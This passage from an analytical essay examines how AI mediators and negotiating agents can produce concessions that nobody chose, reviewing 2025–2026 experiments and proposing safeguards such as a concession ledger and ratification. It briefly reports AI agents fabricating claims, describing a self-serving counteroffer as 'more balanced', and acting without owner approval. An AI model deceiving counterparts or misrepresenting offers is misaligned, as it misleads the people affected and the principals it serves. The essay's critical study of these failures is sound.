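|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | −12.8 | 46.9 | 18.9 |
| Cautious | 11.6 | −260.5 | −82.7 |
| Threat-minded | −196.6 | 53.7 | 26.6 |

The first two columns come from games in which the players' interests often conflict. A negative number means that the players would have done better as a group by not negotiating, even though both sides expected each deal to benefit them, or at least not to hurt them. The players also had full knowledge of one another's preferences, which real parties never have. Some of the averages are very uncertain, and the −260.5 has a standard error of 240. Still, no method was best everywhere, and the one that avoided the traps did worst when most deals were good.

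The "real negotiation data" in the title are position papers from an exercise in which people played countries at a climate conference. A language model turned the papers into five games, each with 22 players and 45 goals. No government made these commitments, and the benchmark has no mediator. It also adds all the payoffs together, so it doesn't show which players the bad deals hurt.

Diplomats have an old rule against this problem: nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. The rule keeps every partial deal provisional, and a mediator that proposes whole packages follows it automatically. But the frontline humanitarian negotiators with whom Benac and colleagues work often build agreements from small binding deals, and an aid convoy can't always wait for a full agreement.

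### False reports

A party can also put terms into a package by misrepresenting what it wants. Jones points out that voters have an incentive to call every issue vital and to lie about their preferences to look like better trading partners. A fixed budget of points stops a party from exaggerating everything at once, but the party can still distribute its points dishonestly among the issues.

The port example has such a budget. If the program maximises the sum, honest reports lead to a package of the road, all-night work and a city-run terminal, which together are worth 65 points to the company. The company values running the terminal itself at only 35 points, while the city and the residents together value a city-run terminal at 55. So the company reports 56 for the terminal, 34 for the road and 10 for all-night work (with 6 for midnight). The new package gives the company the terminal and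 still includes the road, but it bans night work because the company has moved its points away from that issue.

The company now has 80 points by its true values. The city falls from 100 to 35 because it lost the terminal to a preference that the company reported but doesn't have. The residents happen to gain, from 15 to 40. Even the company has made a concession it never offered, on night work, because of its own false report.

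The trick is risky without good information. Had the company reported 54 for the terminal, 35 for the road and 11 for all-night work, it would have lost the terminal and the night work as well, and finished with 45 points instead of 65. Keeping the parties' reports confidential therefore offers some protection. A rule that makes a party give something up to override others can also protect against the trick. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, a parity rule of this kind removed the advantage of exaggeration.

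Bluffing can also put unwanted terms in a package. A party that pads its list with a demand it doesn't care about usually hopes to trade it away later. If a program treats the demand as a real preference, it may grant it, and the package then contains a term that burdens another party without really benefiting anyone.

Casella and Macé are less hopeful about vote trading than about systems in which each voter spreads a fixed number of votes over several decisions. These systems reward voters for deciding what matters most to them, but can't verify those priorities.

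### What a language model adds or leaves out

When a language model writes the package, it can change a party's terms without any trade. Suppose the residents write, "We accept the road if the city builds a noise barrier first." The model drafts, "The residents accept the road. The city will build a noise barrier." The draft includes both the road and the barrier but drops the residents' condition. If the city runs out of money after finishing the road, the residents are left with a road and a claim against the city. Their condition would have let them hold up construction until the barrier was built. A model can also strengthen a clause ("aims to" becomes "will") or add one that looks normal for the type of contract. In the jersey dispute, the AI mediator offered a store credit, which was not an option in the experiment's scoring.

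Benac and colleagues measured how consistent such a reading is. To turn the climate papers into games, GPT-5.2 extracted what each party most wanted and most wanted to avoid, merged similar wishes into a common list of goals, rated each party's attitude to each goal, and listed the actions each party could take. The researchers ran this process five times on the same papers and compared every pair of runs. The actions had an average similarity of 0.960, where 1 means identical. The goals averaged only 0.791, even though each run combined several readings to reduce random variation.

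The difference makes sense, because a paper usually states what a country will do more plainly than why. But the goals matter more to a mediator, since they determine what counts as a loss. If one run lists "protect fishing rights" as a goal and another absorbs it into "economic development", an optimiser that uses the second list can trade the fishing rights away without recording any loss. The 0.791 measures how similar the labels are in meaning, so it doesn't show how often that happens, and some of the variation may be harmless rewording. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since five runs could agree perfectly and all omit the same wish.

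A party is well placed to catch such changes because it knows what it wrote. To do so, it needs to see its own sentence next to the clause the model made from it, not just a summary of the package.

### Is an acceptable total enough?

Terms that no party chose matter little to a party that cares only about the value of the whole package. Every party dislikes something in a compromise, and if the package is worth more to such a party than no deal, it has no reason to examine the individual terms. The internet provider, for example, cares about the speed of its whole network and not about channel 6.

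But "better than no deal" is a weak test. Benac and colleagues plant what they call poison pills in some of their games. One player offers another a joint project worth 30 points to each, and attaches a commitment that gives the proposer 10 points and takes 25 from the partner. The partner still gains 5 points overall, so a myopic player accepts. But the project doesn't need the commitment, so the partner could refuse, wait for the project on its own and gain 30. A better test is to compare the package with the same package minus the suspect term. The deal needs the term only if someone would reject the package without it. Otherwise, the term is there because somebody managed to attach it.

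A package can also be unacceptable to every party even though each of its parts won a majority. In an example that Casella and Macé take from work by Câmara and Eguia, three voters each favour one project, worth 3 to its supporter and −2 to each of the others. Each project would fail by two votes to one. All three voters would also reject a bundle of the projects, because it would leave each of them with 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. But whoever controls the agenda can cut the projects in half and pair the halves. Half of the first project with half of the second is worth 0.5 to each of their supporters and −2 to the third voter, and it passes by two votes to one. The other two pairs pass in the same way, so all three projects go ahead and every voter ends up with the −1 they had rejected. A mediator that needs only a majority for each interim agreement could produce the same result even if nobody intended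 it.

Adding up points also assumes that enough of one thing can make up for any amount of another. The port package with all-night work, no road and a city-run terminal is worth 60 points to the residents, twice what they need. If some of them have a medical reason to sleep at night, the 45 points for the missing road don't make up for the all-night work. Those residents needed to rule out all-night work entirely, which they couldn't have expressed with any number they entered for quiet nights.

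Each such veto leaves fewer packages to agree on, however. With reservation values of 30, only three of the twelve port packages are acceptable to everyone, and all three include the road past the residents' houses. If the residents insist on quiet nights, two of the three remain, but if they also refuse the road, no deal is possible.

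## What have experiments with AI mediators and negotiators found?

No published experiment appears to count emergent concessions directly. To do so, researchers would need to know which terms each party had offered or authorised, what the final agreement contained, and what each term was worth to the party that lost by it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 collected only some of this information. Several measured only the parties' overall gains or how much they came to agree. A few show terms or outcomes that nobody chose. One suggests that people overlook their losses, but its evidence is weaker than it first appears.

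### How often a mediator suggests a trade

In Hale and Gratch's experiment, 164 people played the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The language model GPT-4o always played the buyer. An AI mediated for 55 of the sellers, a person for 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. The human mediators were untrained workers from a crowdsourcing site. Both the human and AI mediators could see how each side had divided its 100 points among the issues.

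A mediator could speak after every message from either side. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of these opportunities, and the human mediators did so at 7%. This is the best evidence so far that language models readily suggest trade-offs when they mediate. But the AI and the humans spoke about equally often, 7.1 times per dispute for the AI and 6.2 for the humans. The main difference was that the AI put more into each message. On average, an AI message fitted about three categories in the researchers' coding scheme, compared with one for a human message.

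Another language model did the coding, which does not record whether a party had already proposed the trade, so the 38% does not measure how often the mediator introduced terms that neither party chose. The coding also seems to have counted vague remarks, since one of the human examples only tells both sides that they will have to make some compromises. Still, a mediator that suggests trades this often has many chances to introduce a term that nobody asked for, as the AI may have done with the store credit.

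Trades help only when the parties care about different things. Hale and Gratch measure this with *integrative potential*, which compares the buyer's list of points, b, with the seller's list, s:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ ‖s‖)

The potential is 0 if both sides divide their points identically and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. The AI buyer always gave 57 points to getting the refund, 16 to getting the seller's review removed, 14 to keeping its own review and 13 to getting an apology. The sellers on average gave 39 points to refusing the refund and 30 to getting the buyer's review removed, and split the rest almost evenly. Those averages produce a potential of only 0.08. A seller who gave 80 points to getting the buyer's review removed and 20 to refusing the refund would raise it to 0.56, because that seller could grant the refund in exchange for the review's removal and give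 up only 20 points.

The AI's advantage over the human mediators in joint points grew with integrative potential, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The pattern was significant for the seller's points but not for the buyer's. Joint points count a walk-away as zero, so a higher score could reflect better deals, more deals or both. The parties walked away from 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a human, differences that chance could easily explain. The analysis of joint points leaves out the disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that AI mediation is better than none. There is strong evidence that the AI suggested more trades, but much weaker evidence that its trades left people better off.

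The AI did calm the sellers. A language model scored the negative emotion in their messages on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score fell from 0.24 before the AI spoke to 0.18 afterwards. Human mediators made no significant difference. A calmer seller may find a good trade more easily or may be quicker to accept a bad one, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Preferences that move during the talks

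The correlation between the sellers' rankings before and after the dispute was 0.58, low enough that the value a seller places on a concession could change a lot. Suppose a seller gives 40 points to refusing the refund and 30 to getting the buyer's review removed before the dispute, and reverses these numbers afterwards. A deal that exchanges a full refund for the removal of the review would lose the seller 10 points by the first ranking but gain 10 by the second.

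It isn't clear why the sellers' preferences changed. The sellers may have learnt something, the mediator may have persuaded them, or they may have divided the points carelessly the first time, though Hale and Gratch tried to discourage this by paying sellers a bonus for achieving objectives they had rated highly. The 0.58 is a single average, so it doesn't show whether rankings changed more with a mediator than without one. In Bergen and Kraus's small roommate study, the ratings rose after a talk with software and fell after one with a person, so the mediator may matter.

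### Good offers and good agreements

A mediation can go badly because nobody thinks of a good package or because somebody does and the parties then agree on something worse. *Who Should Know What?* separates the two. Let S(a) be the parties' total gains from outcome a, a⁰ the outcome without a deal, and a* the best outcome possible. *Realised performance* is the share of the available gains that the parties actually obtain:

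W = (S(a) − S(a⁰)) / (S(a*) − S(a⁰))

*Candidate quality*, Q, is the same fraction for the best offer anyone made during the talks, excluding offers that would leave a party worse off than no deal. The *realisation gap* is L = Q − W.

In the pulp-mill dispute, the department's reservation value is 40 and the mill's is 45, so failing to agree is worth 85 points in total. The best package, four months and $150,000, is worth 150. If somebody proposes that package but the parties settle on two months and $125,000, which is worth 100, then Q is 1, W is 15/65, or 0.23, and the gap is 0.77. If nobody had proposed anything better than the two-month package, Q would also have been 0.23 and the gap zero. A mediator that invents packages can help when nobody has proposed a better one, but parties who pass over a better package that was already proposed need a different kind of help.

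In the trading experiment, two agents running the same language model traded two kinds of resource, and the researchers set what each unit was worth to each agent. Each agent knew its own values. In some runs it also knew how the other agent ranked the resources, and in others it knew the other's exact values. When the agents bargained directly, giving them exact values instead of rankings lowered GPT-6 Sol's realised gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. An agent can use the other's exact values to find a better trade, but also to work out how much it can demand.

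The mediator described earlier, which came close to the maximum with complete information, worked in 30 of these markets. It proposed a trade, and each agent privately accepted or refused. With all four models tested, the mediator did better with exact values, but direct bargaining did better with rankings. The mediator's instructions and the format of the talks changed along with who held the information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

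The result is a good reason to tell a trustworthy mediator everything, but it concerns only overall gains. The researchers gave the mediator the true values, which no real mediator has, and the agents also used the true values when they voted. The experiment therefore could not produce a mistake like the noise waiver at the port, where the program recorded no loss for the residents.

The direct bargaining results show more clearly who loses. Some markets gave the second agent more scope to increase its own share while reducing the total. In those markets, with exact values instead of rankings, the second copy of GPT-6 Sol gained 11 points (as a percentage of the maximum total) while the first lost 22. The first agent could see all the values when it made this concession, so its choice was at least informed.

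Two other results come closer to an unnoticed loss. In one negotiation, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected and got a fairer deal. In a separate price-bargaining experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off than no deal. It did so in 8.9% of negotiations when it knew nothing about the other side and in 5.6% when it knew only that a profitable price existed, but never when it knew the other side's exact value or cost. Since it always knew its own, these were plain mistakes. They are probably the clearest unintended concessions in any of these experiments, although the program was not bargaining on anyone's behalf.

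### When agreement is the only score

*ProMediate* studies negotiations among several parties, all played by Claude Sonnet 4. The six cases come from Harvard teaching materials, and in one of them a drug company negotiates with a health insurer. The study compares two AI mediators with no mediator. The "generic" mediator has simple instructions. The "social" one first looks for problems such as misunderstandings or anger, then drafts three interventions and picks the best.

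Another model scores the parties' agreement throughout the conversation. The table gives the rise in this score from the first ten turns to the last ten, in percentage points. Each cell averages 30 conversations.

| How the parties behave | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
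| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The researchers emphasise the bottom row, where the social mediator did clearly better than the generic one. But when the parties avoided difficult topics, both mediators did worse than no mediator, and when no style was assigned, the mediators made hardly any difference. With 30 conversations per cell, spread over six quite different cases, gaps of three or four points in either direction are weak evidence.

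The score is also a poor guide to concessions because it measures only overall agreement. It averages five judgements, and only one of them concerns the terms. The others are about shared goals, a common understanding, a cooperative tone and a similar way of deciding. A party that gives in politely raises the score just as much as one that finds a good trade. Each simulated party starts with a ranking of the options on every topic, so ProMediate could have measured losses by checking how far down its ranking each party ended up.

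In the same study, a model graded how well each intervention addressed the problems in the conversation. These grades had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement then improved, and agreement often fell right after a highly graded intervention. The researchers suggest that good mediation can bring hidden disagreements into the open. If so, training a mediator to raise the agreement score might teach it not to ask questions that would lead a party to object to a bad term.

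### A neutral summary that moves money

The best evidence of an outcome that nobody chose comes from an experiment in which the LLM facilitator had no package to propose. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three helped to divide a real donation of $7,200 among nine charities. In each round, the members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed the division by text for five minutes, and then divided the budget again. The more a group agreed, the more its final division counted towards the payout.

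In the larger of two experiments, each of 225 groups had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that asked questions when it detected a problem, such as agreement without reasons. Neither facilitator raised agreement significantly, perhaps because agreement was already high. But the share that went to one of the three charities, the Global Fund for Women, was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising facilitator than without a facilitator, and 5.5 points lower with the questioning one, which is about a sixth of an equal share.

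Nobody had instructed the facilitators to disfavour this charity. Parisi and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that the facilitators tended to repeat the divisions that participants had suggested. Everyone then had to respond to an unusual suggestion that the group might otherwise have passed over. One mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed described the same effect, in which an AI's settlement figure became an anchor.

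This outcome depended on the mediator in a way no participant could have noticed, since the difference shows up only across hundreds of rounds with and without a facilitator. It still isn't an emergent concession by the definitions used so far, because the AI didn't compute the term and each participant typed in the final division personally. The analysis was exploratory, so the result calls for some caution. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 chances to find a difference, but the reported significance (p < 0.001) would survive a standard correction for that many. The evidence that repeated suggestions caused the shift is weaker than the evidence that the shift occurred.

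The participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the researchers did not find that participants contributed more evenly. A party's feeling that a mediator listened is therefore weak evidence that the result reflects what the party wanted.

An AI facilitator can learn to be more careful with numbers. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own facilitation rules, based on participants' feedback and 432 conversations that other AI facilitators had guided. A second model judged whether each new version of the rules led to better interventions than the last. Some of the final 53 rules favour asking one person a focused question over offering numerical templates, which might anchor the group's decision.

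The researchers then tried the learned facilitator, GUIDE, on 154 new groups of three that each held a discussion, a negotiation and a vote on a charity. It used 29% fewer words than the facilitators with hand-written instructions, and participants reported less friction (1.42 versus 1.60 on a five-point scale). In the negotiation, participants had to form a team and divide real money under rules that gave them unequal bargaining power and prevented an even split. Of the groups with GUIDE, 76.8% agreed on a valid division, compared with 84.6% of those with the earlier facilitators.

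Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude from the lack of a statistically significant difference here (p = 0.11) that GUIDE preserved all the task outcomes. With about 150 groups on each side, the results are compatible with both no change and a fall of some 17 points. Some of the invalid divisions may have occurred because GUIDE's rules no longer included an explicit constraint on how to split the money. It is also uncertain whether GUIDE caused the lower friction, because the two sets of groups came from separate studies and the people in the GUIDE groups had started out less favourable to AI facilitators.

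GUIDE's task measures record whether a group agreed and whether its division was valid, but not how much the weakest player received. GUIDE therefore measures overall outcomes and feelings, and a group in which the weakest player quietly accepted very little would count as a success on both.

### Letting an agent decide

Agents that bargain for one party have a slightly longer history. In *LLM-Deliberation* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues had language models negotiate over several issues as different parties, each with secret scores for the options. They mainly tested whether the models could manage such a negotiation. By 2026, the models in AgenticPay almost always reached an agreement, and researchers had moved on to studying how good the agreements are and how much people should leave to the agent.

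*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of using the same model. The 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They played three games, each with a different kind of help available. An *adviser* suggested a move that the player could edit. A *coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted. A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but could not veto the move. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help.

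Players most often said they would choose the adviser for another game (44%), followed by none of the three (21%), the delegate (19%) and the coach (15%). But groups gained most when they had access to the delegate. Human groups without any AI obtained 54% of the maximum gain. Access to the delegate raised this by 8 percentage points, the coach by 3 and the adviser by 1. The paper's abstract describes the delegate's effect as significant, but it is significant only before correcting for the testing of three kinds of help (p = 0.033 before, 0.10 after). The figure for groups without AI also comes from an earlier study.

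Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Players with a coach changed their own draft only 31% of the time. The delegate's offers reached the other players unaltered. Time pressure probably contributed, since players had 60 seconds per turn and the model took more than ten seconds to answer.

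This experiment doesn't justify ending human review of terms. The researchers decide what each chip is worth to each player, so the model doesn't have to work out what its user wants, and a player who edits a good offer has little to gain and something to lose. A mill manager who shortens a closure in a draft may know about a customer order that the model doesn't. The experiment shows how review can hurt a player when the model has the right preferences, but it doesn't measure how much review helps when those preferences are wrong.

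The delegated trades contained terms that no person chose, and players authorised them only by handing over the turn. There is no sign that the delegates took advantage of people who bargained for themselves. Those people did slightly better than those who delegated, although stronger players may have been more likely to refuse the help.

### A market without sign-off

A week-long trial at the AI company Anthropic came closer to real life, because the participants had their own preferences and their own belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran among 69 of its employees in December 2025. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to negotiate. Agents based on Claude then posted offers, haggled and closed deals. The employees could not intervene,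 and no agent asked its owner to approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods. (A footnote says that the company doesn't think people should deploy agents like this in the real world.)

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard that he already owned. The agent had judged his taste perfectly, but it lacked the information that he already had one, and a second snowboard is worth much less to somebody who has the first. This is the same kind of error as closing the residents' footbridge and bus together. The employee had authorised the agent to spend money on things he might like, so the purchase was loosely authorised, but he would presumably have refused it if asked. This is one anecdote, but it is the plainest case in this literature of a person getting a term that he had not chosen and had no use for.

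Some agents also made things up. During a long negotiation over a day out with somebody's dog, one agent said it had just moved into a new place. The claim didn't matter there, but in a negotiation over a lease or a loan, the other side might have agreed to a term because of it.

### Losses that people may not notice

Anthropic also ran a hidden experiment. It held the market four times in parallel, and only one version led to real exchanges. In two versions, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

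Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in the first place. Buyers who did so paid no less.

Afterwards, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic concludes that the people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. This may well be right, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. If the two ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, a deal unfair to the buyer and one unfair to the seller can average out to a fair 4. Opus worked for both buyers and sellers, so participants could have noticed every lopsided deal and still produced these averages.

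The other survey results are more informative, though not decisive. Participants ranked all four versions after seeing what they would have bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That split could arise by chance if people had no preference, but it could also arise if three quarters of people preferred Opus. Satisfaction with individual deals was slightly higher for Opus, but that difference was not significant either. Only 52 of the 69 employees finished the survey.

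The stakes were also low. Each version had nearly 200 deals among 69 people, so a typical participant took part in five or six, and the price disadvantage came to perhaps $10 to $15 per person. Someone who mainly wanted to clear out a cupboard might notice that loss and not mind. The experiment therefore shows that a weaker agent gets worse prices, but only suggests that its owner doesn't find out. These price losses also differ from the snowboard case because the participants had stated their prices in the interview, so a poor price could still be one they had authorised.

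A bad price is hard to detect when it falls within the authorised range. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a lamp is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller $60. If the buyer tells an agent to pay up to $100 and it pays $99 instead of $80, the buyer loses $19, but the agent has followed its instructions and the contract contains nothing unusual.

An opponent can cause such a loss deliberately. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a negotiation competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained with one another. Some agents tricked their opponents into revealing private information. An agent that reveals its owner's limit in this way has still kept to it, so the competition is more relevant to unnoticed losses than to unchosen terms.

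The price-bargaining experiment in *Who Should Know What?* suggests how much a revealed limit can be worth, although there the researchers told both sides each other's limits. In the shortest version, one agent names a price and the other accepts or refuses. When GPT-5.1 made the offer as the seller, knowing only that a profitable price existed, it took 69% of the joint gain on average in the deals it reached. When both sides knew each other's exact figures, it took 97%. Allowing six messages instead of two reduced its share to 75%, because the buyer could now make offers too, but Grok 4.7 still took 99% when it opened as the seller under the same conditions.

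## How can unchosen terms be found and controlled before the parties agree?

Researchers can measure hidden losses in an experiment because they usually know what each outcome is worth to the participants. The parties to a real mediation must look for their losses in the draft before accepting it. The port package with midnight work, the road and a city-run terminal is useful practice. Suppose the program rejected every package worth less than 30 points to any party, then chose this one because the product of the three parties' points was highest.

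### A concession ledger

A *concession ledger* lists what each party gives up on every issue, who proposed each term, and whether the parties who lose by it authorised it. The losses below follow from the points the parties entered, but the last two columns are made up for illustration.

| Term | City loses | Company loses | Residents lose | Who proposed it | Authorised by those who lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
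| Work until midnight | 18 | 8 | 15 | The program | No |
| Build the road | 0 | 0 | 45 | The city | No |
| City-run terminal | 0 | 35 | 0 | The city | Yes |
| Total | 18 | 43 | 60 | | |

The package is worth 40 points to the residents, who need only 30, but the ledger shows that they lose everything they had at stake on the road.

All three losses on night work are emergent. The residents' loss on the road is not, because the city asked for the road, but it is the largest loss in the table and the residents hadn't authorised it either. A program that flagged only emergent concessions would flag the company's loss of 8 points and miss the residents' loss of 45. The size of a concession and whether the party authorised it therefore matter at least as much as how it arose.

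The ledger also has the same gaps as the form. It would record no loss from the noise waiver, and it would understate the harm of closing both the footbridge and the bus. Printing "not asked" instead of zero would help with the waiver. For the two closures, a person would need to read the whole draft and notice that they should be considered together.

### Changing the numbers and searching again

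A program can test a draft by changing the inputs slightly and repeating the search. The midnight package won with a product of 186,960, narrowly ahead of 185,625 for the same package without night work. If the residents had given midnight 24 points instead of 25, the midnight package's product would have been 182,286 and the program would have banned night work. That one-point change, too small for anyone to feel, would have reduced the company's value from 57 to 45.

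The form contains 21 numbers, one for each party's view of each option. Nine are zeros, which can only go up, so there are 33 possible one-point changes. Six of them alter the package, each time from midnight to no night work, and none affects the road or the terminal.

The choice between midnight and no night work is therefore nearly a tie, and the program should present it that way. The road, however, is a stable term. Every package without it leaves either the city or the company below 30, so the residents couldn't have kept it out with any number they entered. Stability only means that small errors in the recorded numbers don't explain why a term is there, so a stable term can still be harmful.

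An error of one point is also small. The sellers in Hale and Gratch's experiment ranked their priorities quite differently after the dispute, so it makes sense to try larger changes, and changes to several numbers at once.

The same method can show when a term depends on a blank in the form. If the program gives the residents a loss of just one point from the noise waiver, instead of zero, the waiver drops out of the midnight package. The term therefore depends on a question nobody asked, though this doesn't prove that the waiver hurts the residents. A program could use this test to decide which blanks to ask about, which would matter on a form with hundreds of them. It can't test the effect of an interest that the form doesn't mention.

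Repeating the search with the same numbers can also reveal unchosen terms. A mediator that starts from a random draft may produce a different contract each time, and the clauses that vary between runs are there by chance. Shuffling the order of the options can similarly reveal arbitrary choices between tied options, such as the school route and the industrial estate.

### Leaving out a party or a term

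Another test removes one party's points and its minimum, then finds the best package for the other two.

| Party left out | Night work | Road | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Until midnight | Build | City-run |
| Residents | All night | Build | City-run |
| Company | None | Build | City-run |
| City | Until midnight | Do not build | Company-run |

The residents' answers changed only one term, from all-night work to work until midnight. They would have got the road, and the city-run terminal they like, without filling in the form. Residents can therefore see exactly what difference taking part made.

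The company values the road more than the city does, at 45 points to 35, even though the road drops out when the city is removed. Without the city, nobody competes with the company for the terminal, so the program gives the company the terminal and the residents keep their street. That result is fragile, because it beats a package with the road and no night work by only 3,290 to 3,200, and the road would have come back if the residents had valued midnight at 23 points. The test shows how the package depends on each party, not who wanted a term or who is to blame for it. It also assumes a negotiation over a port expansion without the city, which could hardly take place.

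A program can also remove one term and check whether everybody would still accept the rest. Without the noise waiver, the company has 57 points instead of 58 and still accepts, so the deal doesn't need the waiver. This check works even if nobody knows how much the waiver would harm the residents. But a deal may need a group of terms even when it could do without any one of them. If the company's 57 points included ten small terms worth 3 each, it could accept losing any one of them, but might reject the deal if it lost all ten and had only 27 points left.

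These are ordinary ways to check an optimiser, but no published study seems to have tried them in a mediation between people. Garcia Ayala and colleagues come close to recommending one of these checks. After finding faults in their own designs for more ambitious AI agents, they suggest that software might do better to answer narrow questions from the mediator, such as "What if party A doesn't accept these terms?"

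### Limits and questions before the search

Some terms are easier to keep out of the draft than to find once they are in it. Residents who can't accept all-night work under any deal need a *fixed limit*, which rules out an option whatever the party would get in return. That limit wouldn't make the others worse off here, because none of the three packages that give everybody at least 30 points includes all-night work.

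A party can also easily cheat by declaring a false fixed limit. If the city declares a city-run terminal non-negotiable, it removes the package the company likes best among those three, and the program cannot check whether the limit is real. Allowing each party only one or two limits would discourage this, but it would disadvantage a party that really has four.

A softer version sets a threshold above which the program must ask first. With a threshold of 20 points, it would have to ask the residents about the road and the company about the terminal before proposing the midnight package. It would ask two questions instead of one for each of the five losses in the ledger. A party that understands the question and says yes has authorised the concession, so it is no longer unchosen.

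The program also needs the parties' current preferences. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, participants entered their preferences again when they moved from the survey to the negotiation platform, and the mediators could see these entries. In a long dispute, a mediator might have to ask for preferences again before the final draft. Leo, one of the mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, said that parties start out fixed in their positions but begin to change if the mediation is going well. The researchers warn that software that treats early statements as stable goals may preserve the positions that mediation is supposed to change.

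Residents who have seen that 24 points for midnight would end night work have a strong incentive to give that answer when asked again, even if midnight matters less to them. The program should therefore collect the new answers before anyone sees how sensitive the package is to changes in the points.

How the program asks questions may also matter. Bergen and Kraus found that their interviewing software too often affirmed what people told it. In a second experiment, they changed the prompts and reduced these affirmations from 36.6% to 16.8%, which brought the software level with human mediators. A program that approves of every answer seems unlikely to make a mill manager reconsider whether a closure is worth only 20 points, though the experiment didn't test this.

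### Striking out a single term

The most direct protection would be to let each party delete a term it can't accept. For example, the residents could strike the road from the midnight package and leave everything else unchanged.

| | City | Company | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight package | 82 | 57 | 40 |
| The same package without the road | 47 | 12 | 85 |
| No deal | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The residents' veto gains them 45 points on paper. But the road was what the company received for giving up the terminal and part of the night. Without it, the company falls from 57 points to 12, below its reservation value of 30, so it walks away. The residents end up with 30 points instead of the 40 they could have had, and everyone else is worse off too.

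The company could do similar damage by striking the city-run terminal and running the terminal itself. The package would then be worth only 25 to the residents, who would refuse it. In this case, though, the program can repair the package by searching again with the city-run terminal ruled out. It finds a package with the road, no night work and a company-run terminal, worth 35 to the city, 80 to the company and 40 to the residents. All three could accept it, although the city would much prefer the midnight package. The same search without the road finds no package that all three could accept.

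*Informed consent to the whole package* keeps terms that depend on one another together. The residents see that the deal includes the road, compare the 40 points it gives them with the 30 they could expect without a deal, and accept or reject it. However, they can't remove a term the deal doesn't need, such as the noise waiver. A reasonable compromise is to present the whole package to each party and let any party request a new search that excludes a particular term. The original package stays available until every party accepts the replacement.

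A fixed limit protects terms that no one should have to trade, such as safety at night, better than a late veto does. With a fixed limit, the other parties can see what is off the table before they make concessions. A party with a late veto can keep what the others gave up and delete what they got in return.

### Several packages and time to compare them

A mediator can also show the parties more than one package. Negotiators do something similar when they make several offers they value equally and see which one the other side prefers. By the residents' own points, the midnight package and the one with no night work and a company-run terminal are both worth 40. If the residents strongly prefer one of them, the points don't match their preferences, and the mediator has learned this without asking anyone to allocate points again.

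All three acceptable port packages include the road, though, so a menu of only those three would make the road look inevitable. It would help to add the package without the road that comes closest to being acceptable. That package combines all-night work with a company-run terminal and gives the company 55 points, the residents 45 and the city 25. Only the city falls short, by 5 points. If the residents refuse the road, the parties then know they need to find something else worth 5 points to the city.

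Comparing packages takes time and sometimes a lawyer. Ivy, another of the mediators in Garcia Ayala and colleagues' interviews, saw a case reopen after a year because one spouse hadn't been able to review the agreement with a lawyer and wouldn't sign it. But several of the mediators described lawyers who obstructed a settlement, and the researchers point out that lawyers who charge for their time can gain from a longer conflict. A party may need a clause explained by someone who has no stake in whether the party accepts it.

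Zhu and colleagues propose a *veto window* for software that acts on a person's behalf, presumably a period in which the person can stop a move before it takes effect. The proposal is untested, because players in their bargaining experiment could not veto the delegate's moves. Under a veto window, silence counts as consent, which may be tolerable when an agent trades coloured chips. For a mill closure, it seems safer to require *ratification*, where nothing takes effect until an authorised person approves it. In Anthropic's employee market, asking the owner first would presumably have prevented the purchase of a second snowboard.

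Ratification protects a party only if the text it approved is the text that takes effect. Suppose the company approves the midnight package, the residents then change 25 to 24, and the program switches to no night work, which the company never approved. A record of changes would mark the new term and its cause, and the draft would go back to the city and the company, which lose 7 and 12 points respectively by the change. In its column on AI in mediation, the Canadian legal magazine Slaw recommends a related check, in which the mediator compares an AI summary with the original document to confirm that it hasn't added, omitted or distorted anything important.

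### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to testing a ledger. In the study, 71 people in 23 groups divided goods with Spliddit, a website that applies fair-division algorithms. The researchers explained the algorithm's fairness rules, showed each group a matrix of what its members had entered and what they received, and then let the group adjust the division together.

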